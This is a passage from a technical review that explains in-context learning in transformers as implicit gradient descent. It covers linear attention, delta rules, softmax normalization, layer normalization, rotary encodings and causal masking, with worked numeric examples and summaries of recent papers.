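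Ren and Liu compare it in particular with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same item, such as two crops of a photograph, and different vectors to different items, known as negatives. Some versions of the method leave out the negatives. In their comparison, the key and the value are the two versions of a token, and W is a predictor that learns to map one to the other. The likeness is limited because contrastive learning normally improves the representations and discards the predictor, whereas here the key and value projections stay fixed and the predictor acts on the query.

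Without negatives or a penalty, the loss does not limit the growth of W. Ren and Liu tried to fix this by adding a penalty on the size of W, which in a single step amounts to shrinking the starting weights. In a softmax layer trained on linear regression, the penalty made the final result worse. Reversing its sign, so that it rewarded large weights, sped up training and gave a final result similar to the unmodified layer's. The loss has no minimum, but a layer that takes only one step cannot grow W without bound.

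They also added negatives by subtracting from each value a fraction of the other tokens' average value. With suitable settings, this made training slightly faster. Both experiments drew ideas for new layers from the loss, and researchers working on efficient alternatives to softmax attention have taken this approach much further.

### From a loss to an architecture

If each new key and value updates a running matrix M by a gradient step, the choice of loss determines the update. The inner-product loss gives linear attention. Squared error gives the delta rule:

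Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Mₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The bracket is the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for its key, and βₜ is the learning rate. DeltaNet, the architecture based on this rule, computes βₜ from the current token. The layer computes this residual directly, so training does not have to learn a value projection that produces it.

Wang and colleagues place both rules in a larger family. They start from associative recall, where a model that has read "Hakuna Matata" should retrieve "Matata" when "Hakuna" comes up again. They treat this as a regression from keys to values, solved afresh for each text, and call it test-time regression. A designer chooses how much weight to give each pair, what kind of function to fit, and which algorithm to fit it with. For example, giving older pairs less weight leads to linear attention with decay, and taking one online step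 per pair leads to DeltaNet.

One could also solve the regression exactly. With enough independent keys, the least-squares solution is

M = V Kᵀ (K Kᵀ)⁻¹

Linear attention leaves out the inverse. Wang and colleagues describe this as ignoring the covariance of the keys. The omission is harmless only if K Kᵀ is the identity, meaning the entries of the keys are uncorrelated and equally large across the text. The inverse would also keep the output from growing with the length of the text.

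With a step size of ½ for the first two rules, the running example gives:

| Rule | Matrix | Returned for (1, 0), value 2 | Returned for (1, 1), value −1 | Output for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Delta rule | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Least squares | (2, −3) | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The delta rule stores the second pair perfectly but loses the first, because their keys overlap. Its total squared error here is higher than that of linear attention. Going through the pairs repeatedly would bring it to the least-squares solution, but a model reading a text makes only one pass, so the result depends on the order of the pairs.

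Much recent work aims to get closer to the exact solution, or to control what the memory forgets, without losing the speed of linear attention. *SWGDN* (Song, 2026) summarizes several of these designs. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the old matrix before each update, by a factor that depends on the input. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each channel, and Gated DeltaNet-2 controls erasing and writing separately. MesaNet fits the regression more accurately with the conjugate gradient method.

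Another option is to use a different learning rate for each entry of the key. *OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts these rates as the model reads, using only the keys and the existing learning rate. In models with 340 million weights, this improved recall from the prompt by 32% over DeltaNet. In models with 1.3 billion weights, a measure of the error left after each write fell by 39%, but perplexity and general benchmark scores stayed about the same. Better regression therefore seems to help the model retrieve stored items without necessarily improving it overall.

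Lai and colleagues keep the ordinary linear-attention matrix and add a second one that accumulates residuals to correct the first. In models with about 1.5 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the second matrix improved both perplexity and recall when added to either linear attention or a gated delta rule.

### Choosing what the memory learns

A regression also needs training pairs, and changing them changes the objective even if the formula for the loss stays the same. Most of these architectures pair each token's key with its own value. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) instead pair the previous token's key with the current token's value, so that the memory learns to predict the next token's value. They derive updates from both squared error and the inner-product loss. The variants they tested were competitive in language modelling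 and did better at adding numbers longer than those in training.

When a demonstration's input and label are separate tokens, von Oswald and colleagues' constructed layer stores nothing from them if it pairs each token's key with that token's own value. Pairing each key with the next token's value stores exactly yᵢxᵢᵀ for each demonstration, so this shift replaces the additional copying layer their model needed. In a real film-review prompt, the token before "positive" would still have to summarize the whole review, because a review has many tokens.

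Song changes the pairs by mixing each key and value with those of the three preceding tokens, using attention weights that depend on the content. If neighbouring tokens then have similar pairs, successive updates approximate several gradient steps on the same example. In a model with 340 million parameters, mixing only the keys and values, with the same update rule, raised average accuracy at finding facts hidden in long texts from 35.0% to 44.9%.

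### Reversing the loss

If a layer works because it descends its built-in loss, making it climb the loss instead should do serious damage. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tried this with two architectures that use a small network as the memory and update its weights by gradient descent while reading. They retrained each model from scratch with the sign of every update reversed. They also simplified the designs step by step until only standard linear attention remained:

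| | Language modelling, perplexity (lower is better) | Images from new viewpoints, quality in dB (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

Climbing the loss worked about as well as descending it. Liu and colleagues explain that reversing the update only changes the sign of the error signals, and training can compensate by learning values with the opposite sign. They conclude that these layers work by mixing information in a learned way, not by memorizing pairs.

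This is strong evidence against taking a loss literally just because a designer wrote it down. However, both architectures use the inner-product loss, for which a change of sign is especially easy to undo. Under squared error, the reversed rule would be

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + βₜ (Mₜ₋₁ kₜ − vₜ) kₜᵀ

Learning values with the opposite sign restores the term containing vₜ, but the other term still amplifies what the memory returns instead of correcting it. In the running example, the delta rule with a step size of ½ gives −1 for the query (3, 1), while the reversed rule with reversed values gives 3. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the direction of the step would matter as little for DeltaNet.

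Liu and colleagues also found that taking more gradient steps at test time lowered the built-in loss but made performance worse. This is weaker evidence, because the rest of the model had been trained with the original number of steps. They point out that this mismatch could explain the decline.

### Moving the token instead of the weights

In all these accounts, the gradient step changes a matrix that then acts on the query. In other theories, the step updates the token's own vector. The residual connection adds the attention output to this vector, and these theories interpret the addition as a step that lowers a function of the vector, called an energy.

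Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer*, give such an energy for linear attention. If z is the current token's vector and the hᵢ are the vectors of the other tokens, which stay fixed, it is proportional to

E(z) = −½ Σᵢ (zᵀ W hᵢ)²

A gradient step on E adds η Σᵢ (zᵀ W hᵢ) W hᵢ to z. This is linear attention with W hᵢ as the key and η W hᵢ as the value. When W is the identity, E has the form of the energy in Hopfield's 1982 network, whose states are limited to 1 and −1. If z is unrestricted, E generally has no minimum, because a longer z can always give a lower E.

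This account requires W_V to be a multiple of W_QᵀW_K, and Ren and colleagues note that trained layers often do not satisfy this. More generally, if attention adds Mz to the token z for some fixed matrix M, a single energy can explain the update for every z only if M is symmetric. Symmetry is not needed if M is instead treated as a gradient step on weights, since any matrix can be such a step.

Evidence for one reading is not automatically evidence for the other. Von Oswald and colleagues' constructed layer takes an exact gradient step on the weights of a linear model. It does this by changing a token's label entry by an amount that depends on the token's input entries, which stay the same. The matrix for this update is not symmetric, so no energy of this kind exists for the test token.

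### Scores in place of labels

Some prompts contain neither labels nor correct answers. They list several attempts at the same task, each with a score, and ask the model for a better one. Reinforcement learning has a standard algorithm for such data, REINFORCE, which makes each sampled output more probable in proportion to its reward. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, construct a linear-attention layer that does something similar. Its keys and query are set so that their dot product is the score rᵢ, and its values are the vectors yᵢ that represent the N outputs. The layer changes the hidden state h to

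h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢ yᵢ

As in the energy accounts, the step moves a hidden vector, but here its direction depends on rewards. The step matches REINFORCE exactly only in a simplified model, where the matrix that turns the hidden state into output scores is the identity, and only if the average reward has been subtracted from each rᵢ. With raw rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, the layer moves towards both outputs. Subtracting the average changes the rewards to 0.2 and −0.2, so the layer moves towards the better output and away from the worse one.

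Kaneko and Baldwin then gave five open models prompts on reading comprehension and school mathematics, each with eight scored outputs. Outputs with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. Shuffling the scores reduced the correlations to almost zero, so the models were using the scores and not just recognizing good answers. But a model that had learned to imitate outputs with high scores would produce the same pattern. The prompts also showed raw scores, and for these the match with REINFORCE is only an analogy, even in the simplified model.

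## What softmax and normalization change

Nearly all the exact results so far are for attention without softmax, but most language models use softmax. Adding it changes the output of the running example considerably. The demonstrations have keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values 2 and −1, so the query (3, 1) gives scores of 3 and 4. If we leave out the constant √d, which W_K could absorb, softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. The output is then 2 × 0.27 − 0.73, or about −0.19, compared with 2 for linear attention.

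| Query | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | −0.19 |
| (6, 2) | 4 | −0.64 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (100, 1) | 99 | −0.19 |

The second query is twice as long as the first, so a weight matrix that gave −0.19 for the first would give about −0.39 for the second. Softmax gives −0.64. The last query gives the same output as the first because both keys start with 1. Raising the query's first entry therefore adds the same amount to both scores, which doesn't change the softmax output.

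The exponential in softmax would by itself leave most of the identity intact, but dividing by the sum of the exponentials does not.

### The exponential

Without the division, the output would be Σᵢ vᵢ exp(kᵢᵀq). To write this as linear attention, we need a feature map φ for which φ(k)ᵀφ(q) = exp(kᵀq). This function of k and q is called the softmax kernel. For vectors with a single entry, the power series

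exp(kq) = 1 + kq + (kq)²/2 + (kq)³/6 + …

gives the features φ(k) = (1, k, k²/√2, k³/√6, …). With more entries, φ also contains products such as k₁k₂. The output is then (Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ(q), a sum of outer products applied to the query's features.

In the running example, let the features be the infinite sequence 1, k₁, k₂, k₁²/√2, k₁k₂, k₂²/√2, …. The matrix then begins (1, 1, −1, 0.71, −1, −0.71, …), and its second and third entries are the matrix (1, −1) from linear attention. Applying the whole matrix to the features of (3, 1) gives 2e³ − e⁴, or about −14.4.

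This matrix is a gradient step in the same loose sense as before, but on a linear model with infinitely many weights, and no such model exists inside the transformer. Cutting the series off after the fourth powers still leaves 814,385 features for keys with 64 entries. Even plain linear attention does not literally change the model's own weights. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) found no way to fold a prompt into the existing weights of a linear-attention layer, so it added bias terms to store the prompt.

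Random features give an approximation that takes less computation. Each feature maps x to exp(wᵀx − ‖x‖²/2), where w is a random normal vector. The product of the feature's values for k and q, averaged over w, is exactly exp(kᵀq). Ren and Liu used 1,200 such features for tokens with 12 entries, and found that a model trained on the features gave the same output as the attention layer. But the layer itself used these features in place of exact softmax, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show how well the features approximate softmax.

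The kernel also shows what softmax attention compares:

exp(kᵀq) = exp(‖k‖²/2) · exp(‖q‖²/2) · exp(−‖k − q‖²/2)

The factor containing only the query is the same for every key, so it cancels when softmax normalizes the weights. If all the keys have the same length, the factor containing only the key cancels too, and the weights depend only on how close each key is to the query. Softmax attention is then standard kernel smoothing with a Gaussian kernel.

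### The denominator

Softmax divides by

D(q) = Σⱼ exp(kⱼᵀq)

which is about 75 for the query (3, 1) and 3,384 for (6, 2). The implicit update on the features becomes Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ / D(q), so its size depends on the query. The demonstrations no longer supply one matrix that works for every test input.

Ren and Liu proved that the output of a softmax attention layer equals the prediction of a linear model Wφ(x) after one gradient step on their inner-product loss. The loss contains a number D that they call a constant. In the proof, D is the sum of the exponentials for one query, taken over the demonstrations and the test input's own tokens, so it is constant only while the query and the prompt stay the same. The proof also divides the starting weights by D. Each new query therefore requires a different loss and different starting weights, whereas ordinary training produces one model that we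 can test on any number of inputs. The theorem is correct for each query separately, which is a much weaker result than the identity for linear attention.

The same difficulty arises in *Decoding Recommendation Behaviors of In-Context Learning LLMs Through Gradient Descent* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The paper explicitly writes the normalizer as a function of the query, but describes the starting weights, which contain the normalizer, as a constant matrix that depends only on the task instructions.

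*Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) is more explicit about the denominator. It states that softmax attention is not a form of kernel attention, because of the normalization, and it puts the denominator into the learning rate. With zero starting weights and inputs of length one, softmax attention then takes a gradient step on the features of a Gaussian kernel. Its "context-adaptive learning rate" is lower when many demonstrations lie close to the test input. This is a fair description of what the layer computes, but no ordinary training procedure could set such a learning rate, because the rate depends on the test input, which isn't available during training.

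The denominator also makes demonstrations compete with the test input's own tokens. If λ is the share of the attention weight that goes to the demonstrations, the head's output is

(1 − λ) × (output without demonstrations) + λ × (output from demonstrations alone)

In Dai and colleagues' split, the demonstrations add a term and leave the initial weights unchanged. Suppose again that the test input has one earlier token, with key (0, 1) and value 3. For the query (3, 1), linear attention outputs 3 without demonstrations and 5 with them, and the earlier token contributes 3 in both cases. Softmax attention also outputs 3 without demonstrations, but adding them reduces the earlier token's attention weight from 100% to 3.5% and changes the output to −0.08. Here the demonstrations largely replace the supposed initial weights instead of updating them.

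As in normalized linear attention, the output is a ratio of two linear functions of the query's features, here −14.4/74.7 for the query (3, 1). If we append a 1 to each value, one fixed matrix can return both the numerator and the denominator. This doesn't help the gradient interpretation much, since the appended 1 is then an "error signal" that is the same for every token.

A designer can also restore the single fixed matrix by leaving out the division. Liu and Zhou (2026) do this for the linear transformer in *Ghost in the Kernel*. They point out that the features can then be negative, because there is no denominator to keep away from zero. They also cite earlier work in which a normalization layer stabilized training better than the denominator did.

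### Why the output stays between the values

Softmax attention returns a weighted average of the values, so its output in the running example always lies between −1 and 2. Least squares predicts 3 for the test input (3, 1), which is outside that range. When the values are vectors, the output stays inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

Softmax's average also behaves differently from linear attention's sum when the query is zero or very long. A zero query scores zero against every key, so linear attention returns zero, but softmax weights the values equally and returns their average, 0.5. As the query (3, 1) grows longer in the same direction, the softmax output approaches −1, the value of the key with the highest score. Softmax can therefore copy one stored value almost perfectly, which linear attention cannot do when keys overlap. Repeating both demonstrations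 doubles the output of linear attention from 2 to 4 but leaves the softmax output at −0.19. In this respect, softmax resembles a gradient step on the average loss rather than the total loss.

The limit applies only to the attention weights. A whole layer can still enlarge the output with the projection matrix after attention, or use one head to subtract what another produces, and trained layers do both.

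### When softmax is almost linear

If all the scores are small, exp(s) is close to 1 + s. For n stored pairs, with average key k̄ and average value v̄, the output is then approximately

v̄ + (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ − k̄)ᵀ q

This is a constant plus linear attention, with the average key subtracted from every key. In the running example, the average key is (1, 0.5), so the matrix is (0, −0.75) and the output is 0.5 − 0.75q₂, where q₂ is the query's second entry. For the small query (0.3, 0.1), softmax and the approximation give 0.425. For (3, 1), softmax gives −0.19 and the approximation gives −0.25. For (6, 2), softmax gives −0.64 and the approximation gives −1.

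Even where the approximation is accurate, its matrix differs from that of linear attention, which is (0.5, −0.5) after dividing by n. Subtracting the average key makes the first entry zero. The two matrices agree only if the keys average to nearly zero. The approximation also requires scores well below 1, because at a score of 1, 1 + s is 2 while the exponential is about 2.72.

Softmax can also be almost linear at larger scores if the prompt is very long and its tokens have the right distribution. Suppose the tokens are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance Γ. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(kᵀq) gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and a shifted mean, and the shift is linear in q. For an infinitely long prompt, the softmax output is therefore exactly

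W_V m + W_V Γ W_Kᵀ q

If m is zero, this is also the limit of linear attention divided by n.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) takes this limit from earlier work by Castin and colleagues and proves a bound on how quickly finite prompts approach it. The expected squared difference is at most proportional to ln(n) / n^(c/σ²), where σ measures how widely the tokens spread and c depends on the layer's weights and dimensions. Convergence can be very slow, because a few large exponentials may dominate the sum. The number of tokens that effectively share the attention is commonly measured as one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, this number is about n exp(−s²) in a long prompt, which is 37% of the tokens if s is 1 but only about 0.01% if s is 3.

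The bound assumes independent tokens from a distribution with mean zero and light tails, and the limit is guaranteed to be linear only if that distribution is also normal. A longer prompt does not by itself make softmax attention linear. If we repeated the two demonstrations in the running example a million times, softmax would still return −0.19 for (3, 1) and −0.64 for (6, 2). In a prompt of film reviews, words such as "Sentence" recur in every demonstration and neighbouring words depend on each other, so the theorem gives little reason to expect linear behaviour.

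For regression with normally distributed inputs, Boursier and Boyer show that a softmax layer trains like a linear one if the prompts are long enough. With noiseless labels and suitable small initial weights, the softmax layer's error gets arbitrarily close to zero. Boursier and Boyer give no figure for how long the prompts must be.

### What softmax layers learn from regression

In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues repeated their regression experiment with softmax. One softmax head could not match a gradient step, whatever learning rate and initial weights they tried. Adding a second head closed much of the gap and made the predictions far more similar to those of gradient descent, but the match was still worse than with linear attention. They explained these results with the small-score approximation, in which softmax adds an unwanted offset that a second head can subtract. The unwanted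 terms in the two trained heads almost cancelled, which supported this explanation.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, worked out the solution in detail. They trained single softmax layers on prompts with 40 demonstrations, 5 inputs and slightly noisy labels. With two heads, the layer learned to predict

ŷ = μ [Σᵢ yᵢ aᵢ(γ) − Σᵢ yᵢ aᵢ(−γ)]

where aᵢ(γ) is the softmax weight of demonstration i when its score is γ xᵢᵀx. One head favours inputs similar to the test input, and the other favours dissimilar ones. Subtracting removes the average label, which both heads return, and leaves the part that depends on the test input. In the trained layer, γ was about 0.13 and μ about 3.5. A layer with only one head learned a score multiplier of 0.52 and an output multiplier of 1.42. The two-head layer therefore keeps its scores small, where softmax is almost linear,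 and then enlarges the small difference.

As γ approaches zero, with μ adjusted to match, the result is a gradient step from zero weights on squared error, but with the average input subtracted from every training input:

ŷ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ x

He et al. calculated that the best learning rate η for their setting is about 0.88, and the trained weights correspond to 0.89. Their proof of optimality covers only an approximation of the training loss and a restricted family of weights, so this agreement is useful evidence that the result holds in actual training.

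Subtracting the average can change the prediction a lot when the prompt is short. With η/n = 1, an ordinary gradient step on the running example predicts 2 for the test input (3, 1), but the centred step predicts −1.5. A pair of softmax heads with γ = 0.1 and μ = 10 also gives about −1.5. In He and colleagues' experiments, where the inputs came from a distribution with mean zero, the two kinds of step had nearly the same error.

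Adding heads did not change the solution. In a layer with four heads, one became inactive and the other three together computed the same prediction as two heads. He et al. also replaced the exponential with other functions, such as 1 + tanh(s), while keeping the division. The heads again formed opposing pairs, with effective learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01. The solution therefore does not require the exponential, only a function that is roughly linear near zero.

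Whether softmax helps depends on the test. When He and colleagues tested their layers on up to 100 demonstrations, softmax kept improving, but linear attention got worse beyond 40, the number used in training. Softmax automatically divides by the number of demonstrations, while the trained linear layer has a fixed factor suited to 40. In Boursier and Boyer's experiments, which used the same prompt length for training and testing, normalized linear attention was always more accurate than softmax, though the gap narrowed as prompts got longer.

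Softmax has a clearer advantage on a nonlinear task. Dragutinović and colleagues placed inputs on a sphere and labelled each with the nearest of several hidden class vectors. Softmax attention beat linear attention in the harder versions of this task, helped by both the shape of its kernel and its adaptive learning rate. The nonlinearity of softmax, which a layer has to work around on linear regression, is useful here.

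### Layer normalization

Layer normalization acts before attention, so the sum of outer products is still exact for the normalized vectors. But doubling a token's vector leaves its normalized vector unchanged, so even linear attention is no longer linear in the original token.

Normalization can also distort labels. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each token contains both an input and its label, so the running example's first demonstration is (1, 0, 2). Subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives (0, −1.22, 1.22). The second demonstration, (1, 1, −1), becomes (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). The labels 2 and −1 have become 1.22 and −1.41, so the first label now has the smaller magnitude instead of the larger. Von Oswald and colleagues found that layer normalization lowered the performance of trained linear-attention layers and made them less like gradient descent. They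 suspected that it loses information about inputs and targets, though they thought it might help with inputs larger than those in training.

After attention, the residual connection adds the demonstrations' contribution to the token's vector, and the next normalization divides the sum by its size. A large contribution therefore shrinks what the vector already contained, much as high attention scores on the demonstrations shrink the weights on other tokens through the softmax denominator.

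### Rotary position encodings

Many language models encode positions by rotating keys and queries. If Rᵢ is the rotation for position i, attention compares Rᵢkᵢ with Rₜq, and the score depends on the distance between the two positions. Xu and colleagues include this in their derivation. For linear attention, the implicit update becomes

Σᵢ vᵢ (Rᵢ kᵢ)ᵀ

and acts on the rotated query. It is still one fixed matrix for all queries, so rotation does not break the identity.

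Rotating keys and queries by position changes the training examples in the gradient interpretation. Suppose each position adds a rotation of 90°, the demonstrations are at positions 1 and 2, and the query is at position 3. The rotated keys are (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the rotated query is (1, −3), and linear attention returns −8. If the demonstrations swap places, it returns 2. Real models rotate different pairs of entries by different angles, most of them much smaller than 90°, but the weight matrix still depends on each demonstration's position.

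### Feed-forward blocks

Ren and Liu extend their theorem to a feed-forward block with a relu nonlinearity. For a given prompt and query, relu is equivalent to a fixed mask with ones for the positive units and zeros for the rest. The block then acts as a linear map plus a bias, and the linear map turns the value vectors into the labels in Ren and Liu's loss.

The mask depends on the attention output, which depends on the query. Suppose the block applies relu to the output in the running example. For the query (3, 1), softmax attention returns −0.19, so the mask is 0 and both labels in the loss are 0. For the query (3, −1), attention returns 1.19, so the mask is 1 and the labels are 2 and −1. The test input therefore changes the labels of the same demonstrations. Xu and colleagues treat other activation functions the same way, as constants once the prompt is fixed. Ren and Liu list layer normalization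 and residual connections among the parts they leave for later.

Another approach puts the effect of the prompt into the feed-forward weights themselves. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend earlier work by Dherin and colleagues to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. Let z be the normalized vector that enters the block without the context, and z_C the same vector with it. For a weight matrix W, the change

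ΔW = W (z_C − z) zᵀ / ‖z‖²

makes (W + ΔW)z equal to W z_C. Two such changes and an adjustment to the scale of the final normalization reproduce the block's output exactly, provided that none of the entries it has to rescale is zero. The construction then repeats layer by layer. In Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights, the altered models without the prompt reproduced the original token probabilities almost perfectly.

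This equivalence covers softmax, normalization and feed-forward blocks, but it lacks the structure that suggested gradient descent. Each ΔW is a single outer product built from the test token's own vector z, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Because ΔW depends on z, Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the changes for every generated token. The formula would also work for any other operation that turned z into z_C, including adding random noise.

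### What remains of the identity

| Property of linear attention | Once the other components are present |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations add a sum of outer products | Exact before the softmax division, on infinitely many features. Layer normalization before attention and rotary encodings only change the vectors in the sum. |
| A finite matrix acts on the query | Approximate for small scores, with centred keys and a constant term, or for very long prompts of independent, normal tokens. |
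| A layer can take a gradient step on linear regression | Approximate for softmax, using pairs of opposing heads and centred inputs. |
| One update serves every query | Fails after the softmax division, and again in the feed-forward block. |
| Demonstrations leave the test input's own contribution unchanged | Fails, because all tokens share the same total attention weight. |

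## Causal masking, example order and online gradient descent

Linear attention adds up its stored pairs, so shuffling them does not change the output. Yet language models often give different answers when the same demonstrations appear in a different order. If in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, that form must depend on order. The obvious candidate is online gradient descent, which takes one step per example.

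With squared error, zero starting weights and a step size of ½, the running example gives:

| Procedure | Final weights | Prediction for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch step | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.0 |
| Online steps, (1, 0) first | (0, −1) | −1.0 |
| Online steps, (1, 1) first | (0.75, −0.5) | 1.75 |

The two online results differ because the second step starts from weights that the first has already changed. For any two examples and zero starting weights, the final weights in the order 1, 2 minus those in the order 2, 1 are

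η² (x₁ᵀx₂) (y₂x₁ − y₁x₂)

Order therefore matters little when the learning rate η is small, and not at all when the inputs are orthogonal.

### What the mask does at each depth

With a causal mask, the linear-attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues constructed for regression still lets the test input attend to every demonstration, because the test input comes last. Without position encodings, the layer sums over both demonstrations and predicts 1.0 in either order, so a single masked layer still takes a batch gradient descent step.

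The mask does change what happens at the demonstrations' own tokens. The first demonstration can attend only to itself. If it is (1, 0), a step on it alone gives the weights (1, 0), which leave 1 of its label unexplained. Without the mask, the weights would be (0.5, −0.5) and the residual 1.5. The next layer uses these residuals as its values, so order affects the prediction from the second layer on:

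| Layers | No mask | Mask, (1, 0) first | Mask, (1, 1) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 0.25 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 0.00 | 5.49 |
| Limit | 3 | 0 | 5.5 |

Without the mask, the predictions approach 3, the least-squares answer. With it, they settle on a wrong answer that depends on the order.

### An online pass along the prompt

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out where such a stack ends up. Under the mask, each position j has its own weights wⱼ, and every layer updates them by

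wⱼ ← wⱼ + (η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵢxᵢ) xᵢᵀ, summed over i = 1, …, j

The residual of demonstration i uses wᵢ, which reflects only the demonstrations up to i. More layers can't fix this, because they all have the same mask. In the limit, each demonstration's residual is zero under its own weights, and the weights at neighbouring positions satisfy

wⱼ₊₁ = wⱼ + (yⱼ₊₁ − wⱼxⱼ₊₁) xⱼ₊₁ᵀ / ‖xⱼ₊₁‖²

This is one pass of online gradient descent with a step size of 1/‖x‖², or equivalently the delta rule with steps that fit each new pair exactly. Each demonstration in the prompt corresponds to one online step, and the layers only bring that step closer to its final value. With (1, 0) first, the weights go from (2, 0) to (0.5, −1.5), which gives the limit of 0 in the table.

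In general, online descent reaches the best weights only if its steps shrink over time, and the steps here do not. Suppose a prompt gives the input (1, 0) twice, with the labels 2 and 0. Least squares would predict the average, 1, but the online pass returns whichever label came last. Adding more demonstrations doesn't fix this, because the pass always fits the last one exactly, including any noise in its label. If the labels have no noise, a long prompt can bring the weights close to the best ones. Listing the running example's two demonstrations twice, with (1, 0) first each time, raises the limiting prediction from 0 to 1.5, and listing them three times raises it to 2.25.

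Ding and colleagues checked this on noiseless regression problems with 16 inputs and 40 demonstrations, using the constructed weights. The error on the demonstrations shrank at a steady rate from layer to layer with or without the causal mask. The error on new inputs also kept shrinking without the causal mask, but stayed above 0.1 with it. Even with infinitely many layers, the causally masked model needed more than 100 demonstrations to bring the error on new inputs below 0.01, and it did worse when the inputs did not average to zero.

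### Prefix masks in trained models

A prefix mask lets all the demonstrations attend to each other and keeps only the later text causal. Ding and colleagues trained 24-layer softmax transformers with each kind of mask on three artificial tasks. They also tried shuffling the demonstrations during training, so that the causal model would see each set in many orders:

| Task | Prefix mask | Causal mask | Causal mask, shuffled training |
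|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, squared error | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Nonlinear regression, squared error | 0.00009 | 0.0029 | 0.0018 |
| Classification, error rate | 27.6% | 32.1% | 26.2% |

Shuffling removed the causal model's disadvantage in classification but only part of it in regression.

They then pretrained T5 models from scratch with each mask and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with five demonstrations per question, the prefix mask raised accuracy from 28.0% to 28.8% in the smallest model and from 30.5% to 39.5% in the largest. In three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned with each mask, the prefix mask scored more than three points higher. But PaLM 2's pretraining mixed several objectives, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that a prefix mask would help a model pretrained only with a causal one.

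These gains are also weaker evidence for the online theory than the regression results. A prefix mask lets the early words of a demonstration attend to later ones, which could help whether or not the model performs any kind of gradient descent. An image-captioning experiment partly separates this effect from that of demonstration order. With four demonstrations in the encoder of a large vision-language model, captions scored 102.3 with a causal mask, 104.8 with a mask that revealed the demonstrations one at a time but didn't restrict attention within each, and 106.7 with a prefix mask. So more than half of the gain came from attention within demonstrations, which is unrelated to their order.

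### Learning to predict the next vector

The constructed stack is only one way to use many masked layers, and training may find a better one. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studied models trained to predict the next element of a sequence at every position. This objective is closer to how language models learn than that of the earlier regression experiments, which scored only the prediction for the test input.

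In the simplest task, each vector sₜ₊₁ is the previous vector sₜ multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence has a new matrix. To predict sₜ₊₁, a model can treat the pairs (s₁, s₂), …, (sₜ₋₁, sₜ) as demonstrations and sₜ as the test input. Each position is therefore a separate regression problem, and the causal mask lets the model use all the earlier pairs and no later ones.

The researchers first trained one linear-attention layer on tokens that each contained the current vector and the previous one. For every position in parallel, the layer learned to take a batch gradient step on all the pairs so far. Its loss matched that of a gradient step with a tuned learning rate and starting weights. But *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a sufficient condition on the data for a single linear layer to learn the gradient step, and shows that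 when the condition fails, the trained layer generally does something else.

For deeper models, von Oswald and colleagues proposed an algorithm that avoids the bias in Ding and colleagues' stack. Its layers leave the demonstrations' inputs and labels alone and repeatedly transform the test input x instead, until it approximates

(X Xᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ x

Here the columns of X are the demonstrations' inputs, and I/λ is a small penalty term that ensures the inverse exists. A final layer then takes one batch step and applies it to the transformed input. In the running example, without the penalty, the test input (3, 1) becomes (2, −1). Its dot products with the two training inputs are 2 and 1, so the prediction is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, the least-squares answer. The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect this prediction, so a deep model with a causal mask can be completely insensitive to order.

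The trained models behaved much like this algorithm. A six-layer linear model had almost the same error as six steps of the algorithm, whose settings were chosen for accuracy rather than to imitate the model. Linear readouts recovered the transformed input and the next vector more accurately from deeper layers. Standard transformers with seven softmax layers gave similar results. When the vectors had enough entries, replacing any one softmax layer after the first with a linear one hardly changed the loss. The first layer was strongly nonlinear and copied the previous vector into each token.

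A match in errors is weaker evidence than a match in weights, since any good algorithm for this task should approach the least-squares answer. The single-layer result is better supported because the layer's weights could also be compared with the theory.

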